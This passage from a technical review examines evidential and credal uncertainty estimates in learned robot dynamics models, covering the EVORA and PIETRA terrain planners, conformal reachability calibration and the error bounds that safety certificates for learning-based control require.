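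The training loss gives another reason to doubt the scale. It combines the averaged log loss with an averaged squared earth mover's distance, which penalises a prediction more the further it is from the measured traction. Both terms favour more evidence, and the entropy term that counteracts them had a weight of only 0.00001 in the robot experiments. If the loss contained just the averaged log loss and this entropy term, it would be lowest when the evidence at every familiar patch was worth 100,000 observations. Ten minutes of driving at 20 measurements a second gives only 12,000 measurements for all the patches together.

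### EVORA's trials

Two experiments isolate the effect of avoiding unfamiliar ground. In the first, Cai and colleagues trained the network on data from one forest and simulated driving in another. The "true" traction in the second forest came from a separate network trained on data from that forest. They chose two routes through the hardest unfamiliar parts and ran each route ten times per threshold. A stricter threshold improved the success rate by up to 30%, but journeys took longer.

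The second experiment used Spot, a four-legged robot, with a model trained on five minutes of walking data. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area. Spot made three round trips with the penalty for unfamiliar ground and three without it. Without the penalty, it sometimes got stuck and a person had to steer it to open ground. With the penalty, it needed no help and reached its goals sooner.

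The remaining planning experiments mostly concern aleatoric uncertainty. In a simulation with 40 maps and five random draws of traction for each, the planners received the true traction distributions, so the results do not depend on a network. A small radio-controlled car then drove five two-lap races with each setting, using a network trained on ten minutes of driving. Planning with the average of the worst 80% of traction values gave the fastest times with no failures, compared with using the average traction, assuming no slip, or estimating the worst-case travel time from 400 sampled maps. Results were similar for Spot over six trips per planner. These trials support planning for poor traction, regardless of the kind of network that predicts it.

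The evidence for the evidential loss itself is weaker. On synthetic terrain, Cai and colleagues measured how well the density separated unfamiliar slopes and heights from familiar ones. The AUROC was 0.67 when they trained the density model after the traction network, 0.80 when they trained the two together, and 0.83 when they also used the evidential form of the loss. That last gain of 0.03 is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.07. They rely on earlier work for comparisons with other uncertainty methods, so the trials do not show whether an ensemble would have guided the robots as well.

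### PIETRA's physical prior

A robot that avoids all unfamiliar terrain may avoid ground it could cross. *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces EVORA's uniform prior with predictions from a simple physical model. On dirt, the model predicts lower traction on steeper slopes. In vegetation, predicted traction falls linearly with the height of the plants and reaches zero at 20 cm, slightly more than the diameter of the test car's wheels. The new network also predicts how far the robot will tilt, which the physical model estimates from the height of the ground under each wheel.

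The planner averages the two predictions, giving the physical model a weight of 12/(12 + evidence) because there are 12 traction values with one pseudo-count each. This weight is 1% where the evidence is 1,200 and 91% where the evidence is 1.2. The planner then computes worst-case values from the average as before, and rejects paths whose worst-case tilt exceeds a limit.

The amount of evidence matters more here than in EVORA. If the evidence were 100 times too large, the physical model's weight at the second location would fall from 91% to 9%, and the planner would rely on the network where the network has almost no relevant data. The constant that multiplies the density was set partly for numerical reasons, and a small additional network scales the evidence down for each predicted quantity. This procedure does not tie the evidence to a true count of observations.

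Training also includes a term that keeps the predictions close to the physical model. The table shows prediction errors on simulated rocky terrain, measured by the squared earth mover's distance. For models that needed training, the errors are averaged over five training runs. Unfamiliar terrain means terrain more uneven than the median of the training data.

| Model | Error on familiar terrain | Error on unfamiliar terrain |
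|---|---|---|
| PIETRA | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| EVORA | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| EVORA with the physical prior | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| EVORA, switching to the physical model below a density threshold | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Ordinary network | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary network with a physical loss term | 2.68 | 3.02 |
| Physical model alone | 2.93 | 3.10 |

On unfamiliar terrain, EVORA is less accurate than an ordinary network because its predictions move towards the uniform distribution there. Adding the physical prior removes most of that error. A simple switch that needs only a ranking of terrain by density achieves much of the same improvement. Weighting by the amount of evidence reduces the error by a further 0.08, a modest benefit.

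Cai and colleagues then simulated driving on ten test maps with ten pairs of start and goal positions. PIETRA had the best success rate and travel time. They also tested it on a small car that was trained for ten minutes on flat concrete and turf, then driven among tall artificial bushes and a ramp. In 20 runs per method, PIETRA failed once, EVORA three times and the physical model alone four times. All three of EVORA's failures happened because the car left the arena, which it was prone to do when it took wide turns around unfamiliar ground, so avoiding such ground is not always safer.

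These counts are too small to show that either method is better. If two equally good methods failed five times in total over 40 runs, the failures would split four to one or more unevenly about a third of the time. Cai and colleagues left the ordinary networks out of these runs because they feared that relying on the networks' predictions on unfamiliar terrain would damage the car.

### Evidential dynamics models in reinforcement learning

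EVORA and PIETRA use a known equation of motion to compute the next position from the predicted traction. Other researchers train a network to predict the next state directly, often as part of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They usually use an ensemble of such networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) combined an ensemble with model predictive control. This method matched the final performance of leading methods that learn without a dynamics model and needed much less experience.

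*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents MUARL, which adds evidential outputs to TD-MPC2, a method that plans in a learned, compressed representation of the state. One pass through the dynamics model gives both kinds of uncertainty. The planner penalises paths for predicted safety violations and for model uncertainty, and adjusts the weights of the two penalties automatically. In a task with a simulated car, the evidential uncertainty was markedly better at detecting unfamiliar situations than normalizing flows and ensembles. On simulated navigation benchmarks, MUARL broke safety constraints less than the methods it was compared with, and its task performance was competitive.

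These results support using a penalty to make a planner avoid unfamiliar paths, but they do not establish a bound on the model's error. The planner can prefer familiar paths without knowing how wrong the predictions could be. The coordinates of a compressed state also have no physical units, so a bound on the error in them would still need to be converted into a distance between the car and an obstacle.

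A planner also has to combine uncertainty over many steps. If each step adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the standard deviation after 25 steps is 5 cm when the errors are independent, but 25 cm when the same error recurs at every step. An evidential network outputs a variance for each step, but those variances alone don't distinguish the two cases. A planner that uses an ensemble can simulate a whole path with each network, so each network's errors recur along its own path and widen the spread of end points. The spread still doesn't include errors that all the networks share.

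Direct comparisons of evidential networks and ensembles over several prediction steps appear to be rare. EVORA and PIETRA include none, and MUARL's reported advantage over ensembles is in out-of-distribution detection. The gap extends beyond evidential methods. The motion-planning paper *Terminal Matters* (2026) points out that earlier planners with learned models use uncertainty to favour some actions over others but do not propagate it through the dynamics.

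### Exploration and replay memory

During exploration, the learner seeks out uncertainty instead of avoiding it. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) rewards a robot for visiting states where its dynamics model is uncertain, so that the data cover the states and actions it can reach. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) uses the same ensemble to seek out uncertainty during training and to act cautiously afterwards.

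Evidential networks are also used for exploration, but they often predict something other than motion. *HERE* (2026) uses evidential uncertainty about a three-dimensional map to choose where a camera should look next. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an evidential network to predict future reward, and the network's uncertainty guides exploration when the environment changes over time. An earlier driving system, in *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (2021), predicts control commands with evidential regression and uses their uncertainty to combine predictions from successive moments, rather than for avoidance or exploration.

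In *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026) also predict future reward, using deep evidential regression to estimate how much each action will eventually bring. The program learns from random samples of a replay memory, which stores the state, action, reward and next state of each past step. If the epistemic variance of the chosen action's estimate exceeds a threshold and the step earned a positive reward, they store the step twice, which makes it more likely to be sampled in training.

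The method sets its threshold from the 99th percentile of earlier uncertainties and lets the threshold decay over time. Because the threshold scales with the uncertainties, the method uses only their relative sizes.

The absolute sizes would be hard to interpret anyway, because the likelihood in deep evidential regression does not determine ν, the number of virtual measurements. The original penalty is lowest when ν is zero. Rajakrishnan and colleagues use a version with an extra term, 1/β. For a fixed fit, with c = β(1 + ν)/ν as before, this penalty is lowest at ν = 1/√(2c). If c = 2, then ν = 0.5 and the epistemic share of the variance is 67%. But c is in squared units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would raise c to 200 and the epistemic share to 95% without changing what the program has learned about the game.

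Rajakrishnan and colleagues compared two variants of their method with UADQN, which is based on quantile regression, and CEQR-DQN, the evidential method from *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) that theirs builds on. They ran ten trials on each of nine games and control tasks. One of the variants had the highest average reward in six of the nine. In Space Invaders, the better variant averaged 258, compared with 222 for CEQR-DQN and 78 for UADQN. Some of the other leads were much smaller than the variation between trials.

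UADQN did best in the other three, including Acrobot and MountainCar. No step earns a positive reward in the standard versions of those two tasks, so the new rule should never store a step twice. Yet the new method scored 16 to 31 points below CEQR-DQN on them. Those differences must come from chance or something other than the duplicated steps, which suggests caution about gains of similar size elsewhere.

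### Testing the accuracy of a bound

An engineer could test a bound by recording the predicted range for the robot's position after, for example, one, ten and fifty steps, and counting how often the robot ended up inside that range. The studies of EVORA and PIETRA report prediction error, success rates and travel times. Neither reports how often the measured traction or position fell within a stated range, or how the error in position grew with the number of steps. The EVORA study varied the amount of synthetic training data by a factor of 10,000 and reports how prediction error and OOD detection changed, but it doesn't report the amount of epistemic uncertainty, so readers can't check whether it shrank at the right rate.

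The worst-case traction in these planners is not a lower bound either. In the earlier example it was 0.35, but the model gives a 21% probability that traction will be 0.1. Cai and colleagues also note that treating low traction as the worst case relies on it making journeys slower, which may not hold for more complicated robots and tasks.

Frequent replanning can hide prediction errors. PIETRA's car planned five seconds ahead but made a new plan ten times a second, each time from its measured position. A prediction could be badly wrong about the fifth second without doing harm, because the car replaced the plan long before then. Success in such trials therefore depends on the sensors and the controller as well as the dynamics model.

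The trials put only a loose limit even on the crash rate. With one failure in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, and that figure applies only to the arena and obstacles tested.

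## What a safety certificate for a learned dynamics model requires

A robot can finish every test run safely even if its dynamics model's error estimates are badly wrong. A safety certificate must also cover untried runs, so its proof needs a bound on the model's error before the robot moves. Researchers in learning-based control have precisely defined the condition this bound must satisfy, and evidential and credal outputs can be checked against it.

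### An error bound for every state and action

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, study a system whose current state x and action u fully determine its next state, f(x, u). The motion has no randomness, although measurements of it may be noisy. After n measurements, a statistical model gives a prediction μ_n(x, u) and an uncertainty σ_n(x, u). The proof assumes a factor β_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

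distance from f(x, u) to μ_n(x, u) ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u), for every x, every u and every n.

The probability that the bound fails anywhere is at most δ. If δ is 5%, the bound holds at every state and action at once with probability at least 95%. A bound that held at each state separately with probability 95% would be much weaker, because it could always fail at one state in twenty. Since the motion is not random, σ_n has to represent only epistemic uncertainty.

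Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, need the bound only at a fixed number of state–action pairs in each planning step, whichever pairs those are. For either version, someone has to know a large enough β. Koller and colleagues derive one for Gaussian processes:

β_n = B + 4λ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here λ describes the measurement noise, γ_n is the most information that the measurements could carry about the unknown dynamics, and B is an upper limit on how complicated those dynamics are. With B = 1, λ = 0.1, γ_n = 20 and δ = 5%, β is 3.0. Lowering δ to 0.01% raises β only to 3.2, but increasing B to 10 raises it to 12. High confidence therefore adds little to β once B is known, but B is an assumption about the system that the data cannot confirm.

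In their experiments, Koller and colleagues set β to 2 instead of using this formula, because the theoretical value can be too conservative. Their theorem therefore does not cover the controllers they ran.

Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the safety proof works with any well-calibrated model, so in principle a neural network could replace the Gaussian process. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition and proves that it holds for Gaussian processes. For Bayesian neural networks, the paper cites a recalibration method by Kuleshov and colleagues, which corrects coverage on average but does not establish a bound at every state.

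### From one step to a whole path

Koller and colleagues extend the one-step bound to a path by computing reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time if the bound holds. Their sets are ellipsoids, but a robot moving along a line is a simpler example.

The robot starts at a known position. After one action, it must be within βσ of the predicted position. The next calculation has to allow for every starting point in that range, so the new range has three parts: the old range, stretched or shrunk by the known part of the dynamics; βσ at the centre of the old range; and an allowance for how much the unknown part of the dynamics could change between the centre and the edge. If r is half the width of the range, a simplified version of the rule is

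new r = a × r + βσ + L × r,

where a is the stretching factor and L limits how quickly the unknown part changes with position.

With a = 1, L = 0.1 and βσ = 1 cm, r is 1 cm after one step, 2.1 cm after two and 15.9 cm after ten. If a feedback controller corrects half of each deviation, so that a = 0.5, r never exceeds 2.5 cm.

The planner accepts a plan only if every reachable set lies inside the permitted region and the last one lies where a trusted backup controller works. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again. If no new plan passes the check, it finishes the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues show in Theorem 8 that the robot stays in the permitted region for as long as it runs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk does not build up over time because δ already covers a failure of the bound at any step.

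Too much caution can limit exploration. When Koller and colleagues used the method to explore the motion of a simulated pendulum, four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the last reachable set was so large that the planner explored too little.

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid sets that grow by using a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls as the system approaches its target. They add an allowance for model error to the function's predicted next value. At each point of a fine grid, they check that the result is below the current value by a margin large enough to cover the states between grid points. If the check succeeds throughout the region where the function is below a chosen value, a system that starts in that region cannot leave it.

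### A bound that is wrong at one state

Suppose the model's error at the fourth step of the ten-step example is 3 cm, although βσ is 1 cm. The robot may then be 2 cm outside the computed range. Even if the bound holds at every other step, those 2 cm grow by 10% a step to 3.5 cm by the end. The robot could then be 19.5 cm from its predicted position, although the certified maximum is 15.9 cm. It could hit a wall 18 cm from that position, a collision the certificate rules out.

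The bound may well be wrong elsewhere too. Once the robot is outside the computed set, it may be in a state the planner never checked, and the proof no longer covers what happens next. In the Lyapunov method, one state where the energy-like quantity rises can be enough for the system to leave the region.

A safety certificate's error bounds need to hold only at the states the robot visits, but nobody can list those states in advance because they depend on the unknown dynamics. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic limit of model-based safety analysis: cautious error bounds leave the system little freedom, while bounds that miss the true behaviour may make the guarantee inapplicable to the real system.

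### Two equally good networks and an obstacle

An evidential regression network outputs a prediction and an epistemic standard deviation, so an engineer could insert both into the condition directly. This can go wrong because networks that fit the data equally well can give different epistemic standard deviations. In the earlier regression example, networks A and B both have a total variance of 2, but A gives an epistemic standard deviation of 0.14 and B gives 1.0.

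Suppose the robot's motion is not random and all the noise comes from the position sensor, so only epistemic uncertainty matters for safety. An obstacle is 1 unit beyond the predicted position, and the planner allows a margin of two standard deviations. That margin is 0.28 for network A, so the planner certifies the step, but 2.0 for network B, so the planner refuses it. The training data do not favour either decision. Network A's certificate is false if the true error is 1.2 towards the obstacle, while an error of only 0.05 would make network B's refusal unnecessary.

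When the motion itself is random, the proof must also allow for noise, and the two networks predict the same total spread after one step. Their predictions differ again over a longer path, because a model error that recurs at every step builds up faster than independent noise. If the errors add up over 25 steps, their sum has a standard deviation of 7.9 for network A and 25.5 for network B.

A larger β is not enough to fix this, because β has to cover the worst ratio of true error to estimated uncertainty. Suppose the true error is 0.1 at two states, but the network's uncertainty estimate is 0.1 at one and 0.01 at the other. β must then be at least 10, which makes the bound at the first state ten times too wide. A single β can correct estimates that are wrong by the same factor everywhere, but only if that factor is known.

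The results on training losses make a common scale unlikely. An unpenalised outer loss drives the reported uncertainty towards zero, so no fixed β is safe. With an entropy penalty, the reported uncertainty depends on λ and the noise but not on the amount of data. A β large enough for a state with ten similar training examples is then needlessly large for a state with ten thousand.

### Conformal calibration over many steps

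Conformal calibration can set the scale of the predicted uncertainty by multiplying it by a factor chosen from errors on held-out examples. If networks A and B each output an uncertainty that is constant across inputs, A gets a multiplier about seven times as large as B's, and both end up with the same margin.

That margin covers the measured outcome, including sensor noise. If the fitted distribution is right, 95% of measurements fall within about 2.8 units of the prediction, so after calibration a safety check using either network would reject the step. But calibration does not recover the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

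A proof about a path also relies on the margin at every step. Suppose calibration gives 99% coverage at each step. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Over 100 steps that sum is 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee. If failures were independent, the probability that all 100 steps are covered would be about 37%. Without independence, it could be anything from 0%, if each run fails at exactly one step, to 99%, if the same 1% of runs fail at every step.

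The union bound guarantees 95% coverage over 100 steps if each step fails with a probability of at most 0.05%. The lowest failure rate that split conformal calibration can guarantee with n calibration points is 1/(n + 1). The engineer therefore needs at least 1,999 points, and with exactly that number, the largest error among them sets the margin. The points must also be exchangeable with the new case. For the tenth step of a run, they could come from the tenth steps of 1,999 separate runs. Successive steps of one long run would not qualify, because they depend on each other.

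Even then, the coverage is an average over the calibration sets the engineer could have drawn. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration points and a 95% target, the actual coverage is below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets. An engineer who calibrates only once therefore needs a stronger guarantee.

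### One score for each run

Huang and colleagues weaken both limits by giving each calibration run a single score, which is its largest prediction error over all steps after each error is scaled by the typical error at that step. A new run whose score is below the threshold stays inside the computed sets at every step. The number of runs needed therefore does not depend on their length.

They also choose a slightly higher threshold than usual, so that with 95% confidence the calibration set in use gives at least 95% coverage. This requires at least 59 calibration runs, whether each lasts five steps or 500. In a test with 100 calibration runs, the coverage of the scores was below target for 3.7% of calibration sets, compared with 44.2% under the usual rule. The higher threshold increased the volume of the final set by 27%.

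In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to neural dynamics models. They train a controller and a dynamics model together, calibrate the model's predictions on 1,000 runs, and check whether the calibrated sets avoid the unsafe region for 2,000 further starting states. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, their controller had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps. No controller from the earlier methods they tested had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

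Ma and colleagues' guarantee is modest because it allows a 10% chance that a run leaves the calibrated sets and deducts more for the limited number of starting states. Even if all 2,000 states passed, their formula would guarantee at most an 83% probability of safety.

Their theorem also assumes 90% coverage for every fixed starting state, but conformal calibration provides it only on average over starting states. A run is safe if its starting state passes the check and its path stays inside the sets, so one can subtract 10 percentage points from the share of starting states that pass instead of multiplying that share by 90%. The subtraction requires only average coverage and lowers the best possible figure by less than half a percentage point.

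Scoring whole runs gave almost the same guarantee as the union bound in most of the tasks, and the union bound did better in one simulated drone task. However, with 1,000 calibration runs and a total allowance of 10%, the union bound cannot cover more than 100 steps, while the run-level score has no such limit.

### When the controller changes

Calibration runs come from one controller and one set of starting states. A new controller visits different states, so its runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

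Planning can make this worse. Suppose a 90% margin covers the true outcome for 90 of 100 possible actions and is too small for the other ten. A planner that seeks the most predicted clearance favours actions whose danger the model understates, so it may repeatedly choose one of those ten. Coverage for the actions the robot takes would then be far below 90%.

Huang and colleagues tested such changes on a simulated linear system with five state variables. They compared three quantities for calibration: the model's prediction error for each run, the state's distance from the set of all possible predictions, and the state's distance from the centre of a box around the training states. The table shows the percentage of new runs that stayed inside the resulting sets, against a target of 95%.

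| New runs | Prediction error | Distance from predicted set | Box around states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| New starting states | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Both new, chosen to drive the state far from the centre | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

Calibrating the prediction error works better because the prediction already accounts for the starting state and the actions. The remaining error comes from random noise, which does not depend on the controller, and from inaccuracy in the fitted model. Here the model's inaccuracy was small because Huang and colleagues fitted a linear model to a linear system. The method's sets also had about six times the volume of the others.

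To get a guarantee that covers every controller, Huang and colleagues enlarge the threshold by 2ρ, where ρ bounds the effect of the model's error for all permitted starting states and actions. This ρ is again a uniform error bound, and they leave estimating it from data to future work. Conformal calibration has replaced the assumption about the noise, but the guarantee still depends on an assumption about the model.

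*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction because the ordinary guarantee may not hold when traffic or other surroundings differ from the training data. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) updates the margin as the system runs, but its safety bound assumes that the updated margin stays calibrated. An adaptive margin can keep the long-run failure rate low and still fail at the moment of a sudden change.

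*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a future sample with the stated probability but may be far from the set of all states the system can reach. A 95% set may leave out a rare state in which the robot falls down a staircase.

### Credal sets as interval transition models

For a system with a limited number of states, a proof can use probabilities instead of distances. An interval transition model gives a range for the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A credal predictor outputs these ranges.

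Suppose that the probability of entering an unsafe state is between 1% and 5% at every step. Over ten steps, the probability of at least one unsafe state is between 9.6% and 40%. The upper figure covers the case where the true probability is 5% at every step, so the certificate could guarantee only a 60% probability of safety. The width of the interval matters a lot because small differences per step add up.

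This claim holds only if the true probabilities lie in the set at every state and action. If the robot passes once through a state where the true risk is 20%, and the risk is 5% at each of the other nine steps, the total risk is 49.6%, above the certified limit of 40%. A conformalised credal set that contains the true distribution for 90% of inputs does not meet the condition, because in a model with 1,000 state–action pairs it could miss the true distribution for about 100 of them.

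Counting can meet the condition in a small system. With 1,000 state-action pairs and 95% overall confidence, each interval can have a 0.005% chance of being wrong. If a robot tries one action in one state 194 times without entering an unsafe state, the upper limit on that pair's risk is 5%. Covering all 1,000 pairs takes 194,000 trials. Reducing the ten-step risk to 1% requires a limit of 0.1% for each pair, which takes nearly ten million trials in all. Each trial must also be an independent draw from the same fixed probabilities.

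A network needs far fewer trials because it uses evidence from similar states, but the set then contains the truth only if the states it treats as similar do behave alike. Credal ensembles may miss the true model, and decalibration cannot widen the range for a state just because the robot has rarely visited it.

A further problem with evidential classifiers is that λ sets the width of their ranges. Suppose the true risk at each step is 2%, and a belief-matching network reaches its ideal output. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is 0% to 6.3% if λ is 0.01, and 1.7% to 2.3% if λ is 0.0001. The upper ends of these ranges give certified ten-step risks of 48% and 21%. A regulator who accepted risks up to 25% would approve or reject the same robot depending on a training setting. If only 50 examples bear on that state, the data don't justify the narrower range.

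Even when a set of models satisfies the condition, it can make a proof valid but useless, even for a linear system. One method that Huang and colleagues use for comparison keeps every linear model consistent with the data and a known limit on the noise, so the true model is always included. After five steps, its sets of predicted states had on average 2.6 times the volume of the conformal sets for one kind of noise and 47 million times the volume for another. The larger figure corresponds to about 34 times the width in each of the five dimensions, and arose because the uncertainty about the model multiplied at each step. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 runs reduced the volume by only 1.3% in the first case and 16% in the second.

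### Uses for an uncalibrated score

An evidential score can still help a system that has a separate safety argument, for example by triggering a fallback. The safety framework of Fisac and colleagues compares a drone's motion with the computed error bound during flight, and returns control to a safe policy when the observations contradict the bound. When they turned on a fan the drone had not encountered before, this check made it retreat from the disturbed air. Without the check, it could hit the ground.

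An evidential network could warn earlier, as the drone approaches unfamiliar conditions. To do this, it only needs to rank states well by uncertainty. If it misses a warning, the drone is no worse off than without the network, provided that nobody has relaxed the other protections. The fallback must be safe from any state where it takes over, which is why Koller and colleagues check a return path before every action. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that an earlier method used uncertainty estimates to switch to a more conservative policy but had no proven guarantee.

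Such triggers can greatly reduce accidents even without a proof. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) treat a dynamics model as trustworthy wherever an ensemble's uncertainty is below a threshold, and train a filter that keeps the system inside that region. On two simulated tasks, their method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established methods. They state that safety transfers to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the trusted region, and they check that accuracy by experiment.

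The word "certificate" can refer to a learned estimate rather than a proof. In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) train a network to estimate the distribution of the worst future safety violation, and require a high quantile of that distribution to be acceptable. They report far fewer violations in training, which supports the method as a precaution, but the estimated quantile still depends on an uncertain model.

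A score can also guide data collection. The method of As and colleagues chooses, from a set of policies it considers safe, the one whose path has the highest total uncertainty. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not affect the choice within a given set, but it would change which policies are in the set, because each must be safe enough under every model within the error bound. An engineer could therefore use an evidential score to guide exploration and a separate, justified bound to decide which policies are safe.

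A third possibility is to have another method check what the network proposes. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that takes an action from any learning algorithm and applies it only if it can compute a safe backup plan from the state the action leads to. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as necessary. Only the check needs a reliable uncertainty estimate, because it assumes that, with a chosen probability, the model's error stays within a known set at all states, actions and times.

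Fresh test runs can check safety without an error bound. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests the finished controller on starting states drawn from the conditions of use, and derives a distribution for its probability of safety from the number of failures. After 300 runs without a failure, for example, that probability is at least 99% with 95% confidence. The controller may include an evidential network, even one whose uncertainty is badly scaled, because the test measures only whether the runs were safe. The result covers only that exact controller, on runs of the tested length from the same distribution of starting states. An engineer who retrains the network has to repeat the 300 runs.
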